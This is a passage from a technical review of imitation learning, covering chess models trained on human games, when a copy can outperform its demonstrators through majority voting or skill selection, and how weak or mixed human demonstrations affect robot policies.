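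Chance is a smaller concern for the main result. If the games had been spread evenly over the five systems and the levels from 1000 to 2600, each combination would have had a little under 200, too few to take differences of 30 or 40 points seriously. But the two versions of Allie at the ends of the 2500-rated column, sampling and adaptive search, differ by 392 points.

### What a record of moves leaves out

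A strong player's move often depends on calculation. The player considers a capture, sees that it loses a rook three moves later, and plays something else. The game record contains only the move played, so a model trained on it has to arrive at that move without having seen the reasoning. The model can learn what kind of move strong players tend to make in similar positions, and this is right most of the time. The model goes wrong when a typical-looking move fails for a reason specific to the position.

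In chess, all the relevant information is on the board, but the copy lacks the reasoning that the demonstrator did with it. This differs from the puzzle of the prize and the frog, where the expert knew something that the copy could not observe.

A small number of such failures is enough to lose games. Suppose a strong player blunders once in 200 moves and a copy blunders once in 50. The two are hard to tell apart move by move, since both avoid blunders at least 98% of the time. But the strong player gets through 40 moves without a blunder in 82% of games and the copy in only 45%. People who played Allie repeatedly mentioned its blunders late in the game, although its accuracy in predicting human moves was highest there. (They knew that they were playing a program, which may have affected what they noticed.)

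Search puts some of the calculation back. Allie uses Monte Carlo tree search, the method of the engine AlphaZero. The program tries out a sequence of moves on an imaginary board, estimates who is winning at the end of it, and repeats this many times. At each step it tries the move a for which the following sum is largest:

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result predicted so far after move a, and P(a) is the probability that the copy gives to the move. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total number of tries in that position, and c is a constant. The first term favors moves that have turned out well, and the second favors moves that a human would probably play and the search has not yet examined much.

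Suppose the copy gives a 70% probability to capturing a pawn and 20% to retreating a knight, but the capture loses a rook two moves later. The search follows the capture first because of its high probability. When it reaches positions with a rook missing, the predicted results are poor, so Q for the capture drops. The search then moves on to the retreat and eventually selects it. Allie needed no outside chess knowledge for this, because it had learned from the results of human games to estimate who is winning.

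The best version of Allie also used the time people spent on each move, a trace of calculation that human games do contain. It averaged 50 tries per move, with the number proportional to how long it predicted a person would think. Against 2500-rated players, this version performed at 2528, while a version that used the same amount of computation but made 50 tries for every move performed at 2318. Allie predicted thinking time fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70 between predicted and actual times.

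Adding search raised Allie's accuracy at predicting human moves only from 55.7% to 55.9% across all levels, but raised its performance against 2500-rated players by almost 400 points. A benchmark that measures how often a model matches human moves can therefore miss most of a difference in playing strength.

The effect of search on prediction also depends on the strength of the players being predicted. In the original Maia project, a small amount of search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points for networks trained on 1100- and 1900-rated players. For Allie, search improved accuracy for players rated about 2300 and above. Weaker players often overlook what a search would find, so a model that searches stops reproducing their mistakes. The two projects used different networks, so the comparison is rough.

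A network that chooses its move in a single step can play at grandmaster level. Monroe and colleagues used the same design as Maia-3 for a network that learned from Leela's games against itself. It learned to predict how often Leela's search had tried each move in a position, so it was trained on the results of calculation. The network played at 2374 without any search of its own, on a scale for computer players that is not comparable with Lichess ratings. That was 75 points above the best network from an earlier project that had reached grandmaster level without search. Monroe's network has 191 million parameters and Allie has 355 million, so too few parameters are unlikely to explain Allie's weakness.

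A better explanation is that a network learns little about calculation from human games. Each position comes with only one human move, which may be a mistake, while Leela's search rates many moves. A network can learn to do without search if it trains on search results from enough positions. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found that doubling Allie's size had little effect on its predictions, and believed that the number of available human games was the main limit. A shortage of games by very strong players could therefore be part of the cause.

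### Maia-3 and Matilda

Maia-3's gains in predicting moves were larger at higher ratings, so it probably imitates strong players better than its predecessors did, but this doesn't show that it plays at their level. Monroe and colleagues tested the playing strength of the network trained on Leela's games, not that of Maia-3. The released program, CSSLab's *Maia-3*, makes a cleaner test possible because users can set the rating and temperature separately, and so compare greedy choice with sampling at any level.

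*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) gives more direct evidence of what a model that copies strong players is missing. It combines Maia-3 with the chess engine Stockfish. Maia-3 proposes its 16 most probable moves, Stockfish searches and scores each one, and a small additional network adjusts Maia-3's probabilities based on the scores. Carlson trained this network to predict the moves people played, so it follows the engine only to the extent that people do.

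On blitz games by players rated 3000 or more, Matilda's top choice matched the human move 66.1% of the time, compared with 60.1% for Maia-3. To find out how much of the improvement came from search, Carlson trained two smaller versions that were identical except that only one received Stockfish's scores. Carlson measured error as the average negative log-probability of the moves people played, which behavior cloning also minimizes. The scores reduced this error by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 9.6% above 3000. The version without scores, which had also trained on extra games by strong players, improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. This suggests that a shortage of such games is not the main problem, at least for a model that starts from Maia-3.

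The search scores helped most, reducing the error by 41%, in positions where Maia-3's favorite move failed tactically and the human player avoided it. A model that only copies moves would be expected to fail there, because a typical-looking move is wrong for a specific reason that the player has worked out. The gain was larger in the middle and late parts of the game than in the opening, where memorization matters most. This suggests that the gain doesn't come mainly from strong players memorizing engine recommendations they study at home. When Carlson repeated the experiment with the board game Go, search scores made almost no difference for amateurs but reduced the error by 1.8% for professional games from 2014–15, before there were strong Go programs to study, and by 2.2% for games from 2025.

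Matilda's results are less informative about where calculation starts to matter. Its improvement over Maia-3 was under 1% between 2500 and 2800 and then rose steeply, but this jump largely follows the availability of engine scores. Carlson supplied scores for all positions above 2800, but between 2500 and 2800 only for games in the slower rapid format. Among players rated 2700 to 2800, the improvement was 6.8% in rapid and only 0.4% in blitz, which had no scores, though some of the gain in rapid reflects Maia-3's lack of training on that format. Allie's results also suggest that calculation already matters at about 2300. The group above 3000 has only 105 players.

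Carlson measured how well Matilda predicts moves, but not how well it plays. So neither Maia-3 nor Matilda overturns Allie's result that a model imitating very strong players without search plays worse than they do, and Matilda supports the explanation for that result.

In the project's raw Lichess records, 76% to 98% of the moves by players rated above 3000 came from accounts that were openly bots or that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed these accounts. Without this filter, a model trained on those players' moves would mostly learn to imitate computers.

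### What a lower rating changes inside the model

When Maia-2 receives a rating of 1100, it makes mistakes that it does not make at 2000. The low rating might stop it from representing threats and other features of the position, or it might represent them and choose a weak player's move anyway. To distinguish these possibilities, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected over a million positions in which Maia-2's top move was a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones.

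The researchers first tested which chess concepts the model represents. For each of 172 concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the network's internal activity whether the concept applied to the position. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy typically varied by only 0.6 percentage points across 11 rating levels. A probe trained at one level also worked at the others. So when the model plays at the 1100 level, its internal activity still indicates that its queen is under attack, even when its top move ignores the attack.

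Next they tested whether this information was enough to find better moves. They retrained only the last layer, which turns internal activity into move probabilities and holds 8.2% of the network's parameters. In the lowest band, with ratings below 1200, the model then chose the best move in 82.8% of positions, up from 14.4%. Retraining the layer only on activity from the highest rating still gave 80.0% in the lowest band. The earlier layers were unchanged, so their activity must already have contained the information needed for the better moves.

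The size of the gain partly reflects the choice of positions. Jiao and colleagues selected those in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one, so the initial accuracy was bound to be low and the model could already find the better move. They also trained a separate last layer for each of 71 concepts. On positions that involved other concepts, these layers did worse on average than the original at all but the lowest levels, so the experiment did not produce a generally stronger player.

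In a second intervention, the researchers amplified the internal features most closely associated with a concept while the model chose its move, without changing the network's parameters. This raised accuracy in the lowest band from 14.4% to 42.7%, whereas amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

These results suggest that a skill-conditioned model can play below its ability more easily than above it. Given a low rating, the model chooses moves without using some of the information it represents. A high rating can lead it to use that information, but cannot supply calculation that it never learned. The 172 concepts are all properties of the current position, and Jiao and colleagues left knowledge that depends on several future moves for later work. Their experiments therefore do not test the kind of ability that Allie lacked against 2500-rated players.

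The rating also changes which parts of the network contribute most to a move. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied a version of Maia-3 with eight layers, each containing 16 attention heads, the components that combine information from different squares. He switched off each of the 128 heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. From these changes he calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

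average depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

where the sums run over all the heads. For forks, moves that attack the king and queen at the same time, the average depth increased with every 100-point step in rating. From 700 to 2500 it rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by other pieces. One head in an early layer contributed about the same at every rating. Two heads in later layers grew four to eight times more influential, and accounted for 30% of the total effect on knight forks at 2500.

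According to *Playing Dumb*, the rating changes how strongly the model uses abilities that it has at every level. The results fit this account better than the idea that the extra depth reflects longer calculation. The average depth also increased for quiet moves and even for blunders, which the model becomes less likely to play as the rating rises. In puzzles, Litman found no greater shift for a checkmate in three moves than for a checkmate in one.

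Models without a rating input, such as Karvonen's network, can contain a similar control. Shifting that network's internal activity toward the pattern of strong players' games also mainly restored play that it was already capable of.

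## Can a copy outperform everyone it copied?

A copy can outperform all of its demonstrators if it always takes the most popular action and their mistakes are spread over many different wrong actions. It can also outperform them if people supply most of the data on the subjects they know best. But when most demonstrators make the same mistake, a copy that takes the most popular action makes it every time.

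Zhang and colleagues call outperforming every demonstrator "transcendence." Write R(π) for the expected reward of a policy π, averaged over the situations in a test. A copy transcends its demonstrators when

R(copy) > max R(πₖ)

where the maximum is over all demonstrators k. The copy has to beat the best single person over the whole test, which is easier than beating the best person on each question. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical questions correctly, a doctor does the reverse, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each of them scores 70%. A copy that gets 82% on both subjects transcends them, but someone with a legal question should still ask the lawyer. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, calls beating the best person on every question "super-strong" superhuman performance, and argues that removing noise and pooling specialists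 are not enough to achieve it.

### Greedy choice as a vote

Zhang and colleagues proved that a copy that samples its actions cannot outperform the best demonstrator if all demonstrators face the same situations equally often. The copy's expected reward is then the plain average of the demonstrators' expected rewards, which cannot exceed the highest one. More data or a bigger network would not help, since the proof already assumes a perfect copy.

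A greedy copy can outperform its demonstrators because it always picks their most common action. If a single demonstrator plays the best move with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks at random from all N legal moves, the best move has a total probability of 1 − ρ + ρ/N and every other move has ρ/N. With 30 legal moves and ρ = 0.6, the demonstrator plays the best move 42% of the time and each of the others 2%. A greedy copy plays the best move every time, even though the demonstrator plays it less than half the time.

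A greedy copy can also outperform a group of specialists who are each perfect in one area and guess at random in all the others. With ten specialists and 30 possible answers, the right answer gets 10% from the specialist who knows it and 3% from the others' lucky guesses, while each wrong answer gets 3%. The greedy copy is therefore right in every area, and it beats each of the ten specialists as long as the test covers more than one area. Zhang and colleagues showed that, in both cases, sampling at any temperature below some threshold also beats the best demonstrator.

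Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote among the demonstrators. They picture a beginner who plays chess in front of an auditorium of 1000-rated players and always makes the move that the audience shouts loudest. Maia's developers similarly compared their network to a committee.

The winning move needs only more votes than any other, and each demonstrator splits their vote among moves according to how often they choose each one. Suppose one player chooses bad move A 60% of the time and good move B 40% of the time, while another chooses bad move C 60% of the time and B 40%. Both prefer a bad move, but the average gives B 40% and A and C 30% each.

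### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues noticed that the bot maia1 played well above its training band, so they tested the effect directly. They trained several networks, called ChessFormer, on Lichess games from January to October 2023. ChessFormer 1000 learned only from players rated up to 1000, while the limits for ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500 were 1300 and 1500. The models read and wrote games as text, one character at a time, and were not given a board or the rules.

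Each model played 100 games against each of three levels of the engine Stockfish, and lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded their ceilings only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. ChessFormer 1500 also reached about 1500, so it did not exceed its ceiling. It was probably still better than most of the players it copied, since many of them were rated below 1500.

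The ratings are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues rated the Stockfish levels by playing them against three Maia bots, and maia1's blitz rating was about 200 points higher than Maia's performance against 1100-rated people in the Allie study. If ChessFormer's ratings are too high by a similar amount, ChessFormer 1000 is still well ahead of the players it copied, but ChessFormer 1300 is only about level with the best of its players. The error may be smaller than that, because maia9, another of the three bots, was probably rated too low.

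Sampling from the models at low temperature also isn't quite the vote that the theory assumes, because it favors the most probable next character rather than the most probable move. Suppose 40% of players push a pawn to e4, 30% move one knight, and 30% move the other. Knight moves begin with N in chess notation, so N has a probability of 60% as the first character. The model then moves a knight, although e4 is the most popular single move.

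To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues analyzed 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at a temperature of 0.001 against Stockfish's level 1. In each position, they drew 100 moves at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised this chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to 39.95%. In some positions, the gain exceeded 5 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model improves a lot in a few positions and little in most, which fits the idea that weak players lose games through occasional blunders. A more direct test would use the low temperature only in the positions with large gains and check whether the model's rating rises as much.

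At the low temperature, the model was nearly greedy but still chose Stockfish's top move only 29.6% of the time. It chose one of Stockfish's top five moves 66.9% of the time. At a temperature of 1, these rates were 22.6% and 56.3%.

### Why did ChessFormer 1500 not exceed its ceiling?

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that stronger players' moves are less diverse. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, so a vote among many such players recovers 1500-level play. But a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors, perhaps because many players share the errors that remain.

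They tested this by measuring how evenly players' choices were spread over the legal moves. Their measure, normalized entropy, is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. The average entropy was highest in the data for ChessFormer 1000 and lowest in the data for ChessFormer 1500, as their explanation requires.

This is weak evidence. The measure only works for positions that many people have reached, so it covers only about 3,000 positions in each dataset, mainly from openings and endgames. Most middlegame positions are unique, and many decisive blunders probably happen in the middlegame. Players can also choose different moves without making mistakes, so a position with five equally good moves can have high entropy even if nobody goes wrong.

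Alternatively, the network itself may have been the limit. All three models ended up near 1500, as we would expect if a network of this size, playing without a board, could not play much better whichever players it copied. Training the same network on two sets of players with equal ratings but different amounts of disagreement would help to separate the explanations.

Zhang and colleagues varied the experts' diversity directly in a simulation. Five artificial experts sorted points into ten classes, each using a differently distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on 10,000 of their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. This confirms that the mechanism works when errors are independent by design, but it doesn't establish that a lack of diversity held back ChessFormer 1500.

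Allie, which has seven times as many parameters, also played well below the level of its 2500-rated opponents when it always chose its most probable move, probably because choosing the most common human move can't replace the calculation behind strong players' moves.

### Independent and shared errors

The benefit of voting depends on how often the voters are right and whether they go wrong together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the first result of this kind is from 1785, by the French mathematician Condorcet. Suppose n voters choose between two options, where n is odd. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

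Σ C(n, m) pᵐ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, summed over m from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to pick m voters out of n. The table uses values calculated by List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*. The last column follows by subtraction, since a group that is right 40% of the time is wrong 60% of the time.

| Number of voters | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 60% | Each right 40% |
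|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 52.7% | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 51 | 55.7% | 92.6% | 7.4% |
| 101 | 58.0% | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| 1,001 | 73.7% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

A majority of 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, which is much worse than any one of them alone.

When there are more than two options, a group can often choose the right one even if its members are usually wrong. List and Goodin proved that the right option becomes almost certain to win as the number of voters grows, provided each voter is more likely to choose it than any other single option. For example, if 101 voters each have a 35% chance of choosing the right one of five options, and at most a 20% chance of choosing any particular wrong one, the right option wins 97.4% of the time.

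Abreu and colleagues used this effect to get accurate answers from very unreliable experts. They made up about 54,500 facts about fictional people and places, so that none could have appeared in their language model's earlier training data. Each of 100 artificial experts was right about a random 20% of the facts and wrong about the rest. After training on the experts' writing, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy choice, but with sampling its accuracy was close to the experts' own 20%. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

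Abreu and colleagues made these errors independent. Real people's errors are usually not independent, even if the people never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to common causes, such as misleading evidence that everyone has seen or a method that everyone has learned. Chess players, for example, may make the same mistake because they studied the same books or saw the same tempting capture.

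Suppose players choose between two moves. In 80% of positions, each player finds the right move with probability 70%. The other 20% are traps, where each finds it with probability 20%. Each player is then right 60% of the time, like the voters in the table. But a majority of 101 such players is right in almost every ordinary position and wrong in almost every trap, so it is right about 80% of the time rather than 98%, and adding more players would not help. In the traps, a copy that samples its moves is right 20% of the time, as the players are, while one that chooses greedily is almost never right.

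The general result is that a very large majority is right as often as the shared circumstances favor the right answer, plus half the time that they favor neither side. *Odds Law* (2026) also gives a way to estimate how much correlation reduces the value of extra votes. If any two voters' answers have a correlation of γ, the vote share of n voters is about as stable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

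independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones, and 101 voters are worth about nine. Nine independent voters who are each right 60% of the time have a correct majority only 73% of the time.

AI models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote also scored lower because it counted weak and strong models equally. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably share more errors than people do. But people share errors too, as Maia's ability to predict some blunders showed.

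### When people write mostly about what they know

A copy can avoid some shared misconceptions if the people who hold them rarely write about the subject. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection and distinguish it from skill denoising, in which voting removes independent errors. Skill selection can let a copy outperform every demonstrator even when it samples, because the demonstrators don't have equal weight in every situation.

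Suppose the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the doctor 80% of the text about medicine. On legal questions, the copy is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%, and likewise on medical questions. If both wrote equally about everything, the copy would score 70%, no better than either of them. If each wrote 80% of the text about the other's subject, it would score 58%.

For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that a sampling copy can transcend only if

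E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0

Here r is a demonstrator's expected reward on a question, g is the demonstrator's share of the data on that question, and E is the average over the test. So on average, whoever is better at a question must also supply more of the data on it. In the example with specialized writing, the expression is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for both subjects.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. It also holds when one demonstrator is better than the other at everything and writes more about everything, but a copy that mixes in the weaker demonstrator's answers cannot beat the stronger one.

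In their experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the fictional facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert different accuracy in different areas. An expert with accuracy s in an area wrote down a fact from it with probability

αs + (1 − α)

where α controls how closely people keep to what they know. At α = 1, an expert with 90% accuracy in one area and 5% in another is 18 times as likely to write down a fact from the first area. At α = 0.8, the ratio is a little under 4. The model's accuracy rose with α and, with enough experts, was almost perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

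Nothing in the experiment made many experts believe the same falsehood, so it does not show that selection overcomes shared misconceptions. The model also chose greedily, so voting could remove scattered errors as well.

The people who write most about a subject are not always the best informed. Cunningham gives conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as likely exceptions, where a copy could do worse than the average person. For example, a model trained on what people write about star signs will mostly copy people who believe in astrology.

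### Questions that no demonstrator could answer

Selection requires at least one demonstrator who knows the answer. Abreu and colleagues call it skill generalization when no demonstrator knows the answer but the model can combine what different demonstrators know. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a film and another knows which award that writer received. Neither can say which award the film's writer received, but a model that learned from both might be able to.

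To test this, researchers trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts, each with both steps in one expert's area. The model then answered questions whose two steps came from different experts. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common answer of the right type. It recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so memory was not the problem.

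Adding more two-step examples helped steadily, but these are limited to what individual experts know. Writing the single facts in more varied language raised accuracy from 34% to 37%, while varying the wording of the two-step facts made no difference. Training the model to name the intermediate person before answering helped most, raising accuracy to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, because for each step, some expert knows the answer.

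They explain why a model might learn to combine facts by assuming that it prefers the simplest rule that fits its training data. Memorizing every two-step fact requires one entry for each. A model that looks up two single facts in turn needs to store only the single facts, plus some fixed cost for combining them. The second method is therefore simpler when

number of two-step facts in training ≥ number of single facts + cost of combining

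The experiment had 80,000 two-step facts and about 54,500 single facts, so it met this condition unless combining facts adds a lot of complexity. The model still got two thirds of the questions wrong, so either combining does add that much complexity or real networks are less biased toward simple rules than the argument assumes.

Cunningham suggested a real example of such a combination, translation between two languages when no one person speaks both, but knew of no confirmed case. Even that translation would follow from things people already knew. Zhang and colleagues state that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the abilities of human experts or reason abstractly in new ways. Abreu and colleagues note that their three categories do not cover discovering new skills.

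## How much do weak demonstrations cost a robot policy?

On one simulated assembly task, 100 demonstrations from inexperienced operators train a robot about as well as 65 from experienced ones if the robot has 25 seconds to finish, and about as well as 90 if it has 100 seconds. Most of the difference on that task is in speed. Combining the two groups' demonstrations reduces performance beyond what the weaker demonstrations explain, probably because people do the task in different ways or at different speeds, whatever their skill.

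### Robomimic's six operators

The operators are the six people in the robomimic dataset who are labeled Better, Okay or Worse, with two in each group. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), they used smartphones to steer simulated robot arms over the internet, and each recorded 50 demonstrations of most tasks. The table gives success rates on Square, the task of fitting a square nut over a rod, for a policy that uses only the current observation and for one with a short memory.

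| Demonstrations | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Worse | 22% | 39% |
| 100 Okay | 27% | 45% |
| 100 Better | 59% | 66% |
| 100 Worse and 100 Okay | 29% | 55% |
| 100 Worse and 100 Better | 47% | 73% |
| 100 Okay and 100 Better | 57% | 74% |
| 200 from one experienced operator | 79% | 84% |

Adding 100 Worse demonstrations to 100 Better ones lowered the success rate of the policy without memory from 59% to 47%, but raised the success rate of the policy with memory from 66% to 73%. Memory may help because recent movements show whose style the policy is following, so it can continue in that style. For both policies, 200 demonstrations from one person worked better than 200 from four. That person was experienced as well as consistent, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered.

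Mandlekar and colleagues also ran a simple test of averaging on a second task, Can, in which the robot moves a soda can from one bin to another. From each of 100 starting positions, an experienced operator recorded one success and one deliberate failure, throwing the can out of the robot's reach. A perfect copy of this mixture would succeed half the time. The policy with memory reached 70%, but the researchers tested 40 versions saved during each training run, with 50 attempts per version, and reported the best. If every version had a true success rate of 50%, the best of 40 would still score about 65% by chance. Trained on 100 good demonstrations and no failures, the same kind of policy succeeded almost every time.

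Success rates alone don't show how many weak demonstrations would replace a good one. On Can, the policy with memory reached 92% with Worse demonstrations and 99% with Better ones. The gap looks much smaller than on Square, but both rates are close to 100%, so there is little room for a difference.

### Counting the cost in demonstrations

Guo and colleagues therefore measured a data multiple, the ratio of how many demonstrations two training sets need to reach the same success rate. They trained 768 policies with memory on Square, using 12 to 100 demonstrations from the Better operators, the Worse operators or both. Each policy made 100 attempts of up to 200 seconds. They recorded when each attempt first succeeded, so they could score the same attempts at any time limit up to 200 seconds.

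They fitted a line for each type of training set:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = c + b ln N

Here q is the success rate, N is the number of demonstrations, c depends on the type of set, and b is a slope that all the sets share. On Square, b is about 1.6, so doubling the number of demonstrations roughly triples the odds of success. A Worse set of kN demonstrations matches a Better set of N when

k = exp((c(Better) − c(Worse)) / b)

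This k is the data multiple. The table shows its value for sets made up entirely of Worse demonstrations.

| Time limit | Square | Can |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 1.55 | 1.88 |
| 40 seconds | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| 100 seconds | 1.11 | 1.61 |
| 200 seconds | 1.08 | 1.58 |

At 25 seconds on Square, it takes about 62 Worse demonstrations to match 40 Better ones. The 95% interval for the ratio of Worse to Better demonstrations is 1.39 to 1.73 at 25 seconds and 1.02 to 1.22 at 100 seconds. These intervals account only for randomness in training, so they don't measure how much the result would change with other operators.

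The single slope is also an approximation. At 25 seconds, success rose a little more slowly with N in the sets that contained Worse demonstrations. If the multiple reflected this difference, it would grow by about 31% (interval 5% to 68%) between 12 and 100 demonstrations. Weak demonstrations may therefore do more harm in larger collections than the table shows.

### Slowness and failure

With 100 demonstrations on Square, policies trained on Worse data succeeded in 35% of attempts within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds. For Better data, the rates were 55% and 57%. The Worse policies were slow even when nothing went wrong. In attempts with a single grasp, they took 1.95 times as long from grasp to finish as the Better policies, a slightly larger gap than the one between the operators themselves.

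The result was even clearer in a smaller experiment with a diffusion policy. Within 25 seconds, the policy succeeded 75% of the time when trained on 100 Better demonstrations and 62% when trained on 100 Worse ones. Within 100 seconds, the rates were 76% and 75%, so the weak demonstrations made this policy slower but hardly less likely to succeed.

In the main experiment, which had a 100-second limit, the Worse policies achieved 26% fewer successes per hour of operation than the Better ones. Worse demonstrations also take about twice as long to record. At the 25-second standard, Guo and colleagues calculate that replacing the Better operators with the Worse ones would save money only if the Worse operators earned less than a third as much per hour.

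Extending the time limit from 25 to 100 seconds removed about a quarter of the gap on Can, compared with three quarters on Square, measured by the logarithm of the multiple. Most of the gap on Can therefore came from attempts that failed even with more time. The experiments don't show why the two tasks differ.

On Square, the Better and Worse operators completed the task in all 200 of their recorded demonstrations, so a perfect copy of either group would also succeed every time if it had long enough. Even the policies trained on the Better operators' demonstrations failed in more than 40% of attempts, and they couldn't have copied those failures from the data. Weak demonstrations here mainly add time and make learning harder. The averaging formula leaves out these effects because it assumes perfect learning.

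### The extra cost of mixing

Suppose that every demonstration keeps its value when an engineer mixes the two groups. At 25 seconds on Square, a Worse demonstration is worth 1/1.55, or 0.65, of a Better one. The average value in a half-and-half set is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.82

so the set should need 1/0.82, or 1.22, times as many demonstrations as an all-Better set. Guo and colleagues call this the additive prediction.

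The mixed sets needed 1.37 times as many demonstrations, about 13% more than predicted, with an interval from 6% to 21%. Matching 40 Better demonstrations thus takes a mixed set of about 55 instead of the predicted 49. The excess stayed at 13% to 14% for every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, so late finishes don't explain it. On Can, the excess was 9%, with an interval from 1% to 17%.

With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, the mixed set even did worse than the all-Worse set, succeeding in 47% of attempts compared with 52%. The interval for this difference runs from 1 to 9 percentage points. The additive prediction cannot produce this result, because a Better demonstration always counts for at least as much as a Worse one under it. But with 24 demonstrations the two sets did equally well at 100 seconds, and with 100 demonstrations and a 25-second limit the mixed set was slightly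 ahead.

Robomimic's default settings give slow demonstrations extra weight, which was one possible cause of the excess. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained another 576 policies, half of them with a sampler that gave every demonstration equal weight. The excess at 25 seconds was 14% with equal weights and 15% with the default sampler, so the extra weight on slow operators' demonstrations is not the main cause.

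Weak demonstrations that a team already has can still be worth keeping. Adding Worse demonstrations to an equal number of Better ones raised success at all four sizes tested. Adding 40 Worse demonstrations to 40 Better ones helped as much as about 18 more Better ones. The 47% result comes from comparing sets of the same total size, where each Worse demonstration replaces a Better one.

### Different methods or different skill

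Mixing demonstrators also hurts a policy when they are all skilled. The advantage of taking all 40 demonstrations from one Better operator instead of both was as large at 100 seconds as at 25. The mixture needed about 40% more demonstrations than the two operators' separate results predicted. If neither operator's recordings had helped the policy learn the other's way of working, 40 mixed demonstrations would have been only as useful as 20 from one operator, and the mixture would have needed 100% more. The actual increase was much smaller, so the two operators' ways of working evidently had a good deal in common.

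The 13% excess understates the effect of mixing operators, because the all-Better and all-Worse sets it is calculated from already combine two operators each. The half-and-half set needed about 50% more demonstrations than predicted from the four operators' separate results.

The operators' individual results also show how rough the labels are. One Worse operator's demonstrations were much less useful than the other's, with multiples of 2.53 and 1.41 relative to the average Better operator. The operator at 1.41 did slightly better than one of the Okay operators, whose multiple was 1.58, although each figure comes from only three training runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives a more serious example of a mismatch between quality and usefulness.

 

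On a box-tucking task in those experiments, choosing demonstrations by measured quality lowered success because the strategies the policy learned from the high-quality demonstrations failed in testing.

At 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, pairs of one Better and one Worse operator ranged from needing 39% more demonstrations than the additive prediction to needing 14% fewer. Much of this spread probably arises because the prediction treats the two Worse operators as equally useful. Guo and colleagues then accounted for each operator's individual value and for the usual penalty of combining two people, which they took from the Better pair. They detected no further penalty from combining a skilled operator with an unskilled one. The penalty for mixing operators may therefore depend more on how many people contribute than on how much their skill differs.

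An earlier experiment supports this. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, trained a policy on 50 Square demonstrations from a single experienced operator, and it succeeded 38.7% of the time. Adding 50 more from the same person, one of the two Better operators, raised this to 54.3%. Adding 50 from the other Better operator instead raised it only to 40.3%, and adding 50 from one of the Okay operators lowered it to 27.3%. Lack of skill doesn't explain the small gain from the second Better operator, since the two operators' demonstrations were about equally useful on their own in the newer tests. However, these policies had no memory and learned by minimizing squared error, so averaging the operators' actions probably made the conflict between their demonstrations worse.

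Gandhi and colleagues also had a real robot slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. A policy trained on 15 demonstrations from one person, who always tilted the pan forward, succeeded 60% of the time. Four other people then added five demonstrations each, and the resulting policies averaged 30%. Some of these people had tilted the pan sideways, and one policy mixed the two movements and failed. When the same four people saw the original method and got feedback on how closely they followed it, their new demonstrations raised success to 85%. They were also more practiced by then, which may account for part of the gain.

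Differences in speed could produce the same conflict as differences in method, because two people who follow the same path at different speeds record different actions for the same position. Policies trained on one Better operator's demonstrations typically finished Square in 7.6 seconds, and those trained on the other's in 11.2 seconds. The policies in the main experiment cleared their memory every half second, so it held little evidence of which operator's pace they were following.

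None of these experiments completely separates method, speed and skill. The measurements of the excess come from two simulated tasks and four people, and the policies received exact object positions instead of camera images. A stronger test would have the same operators record the task using two prescribed methods and two prescribed speeds.

### Mixtures with artificial noise

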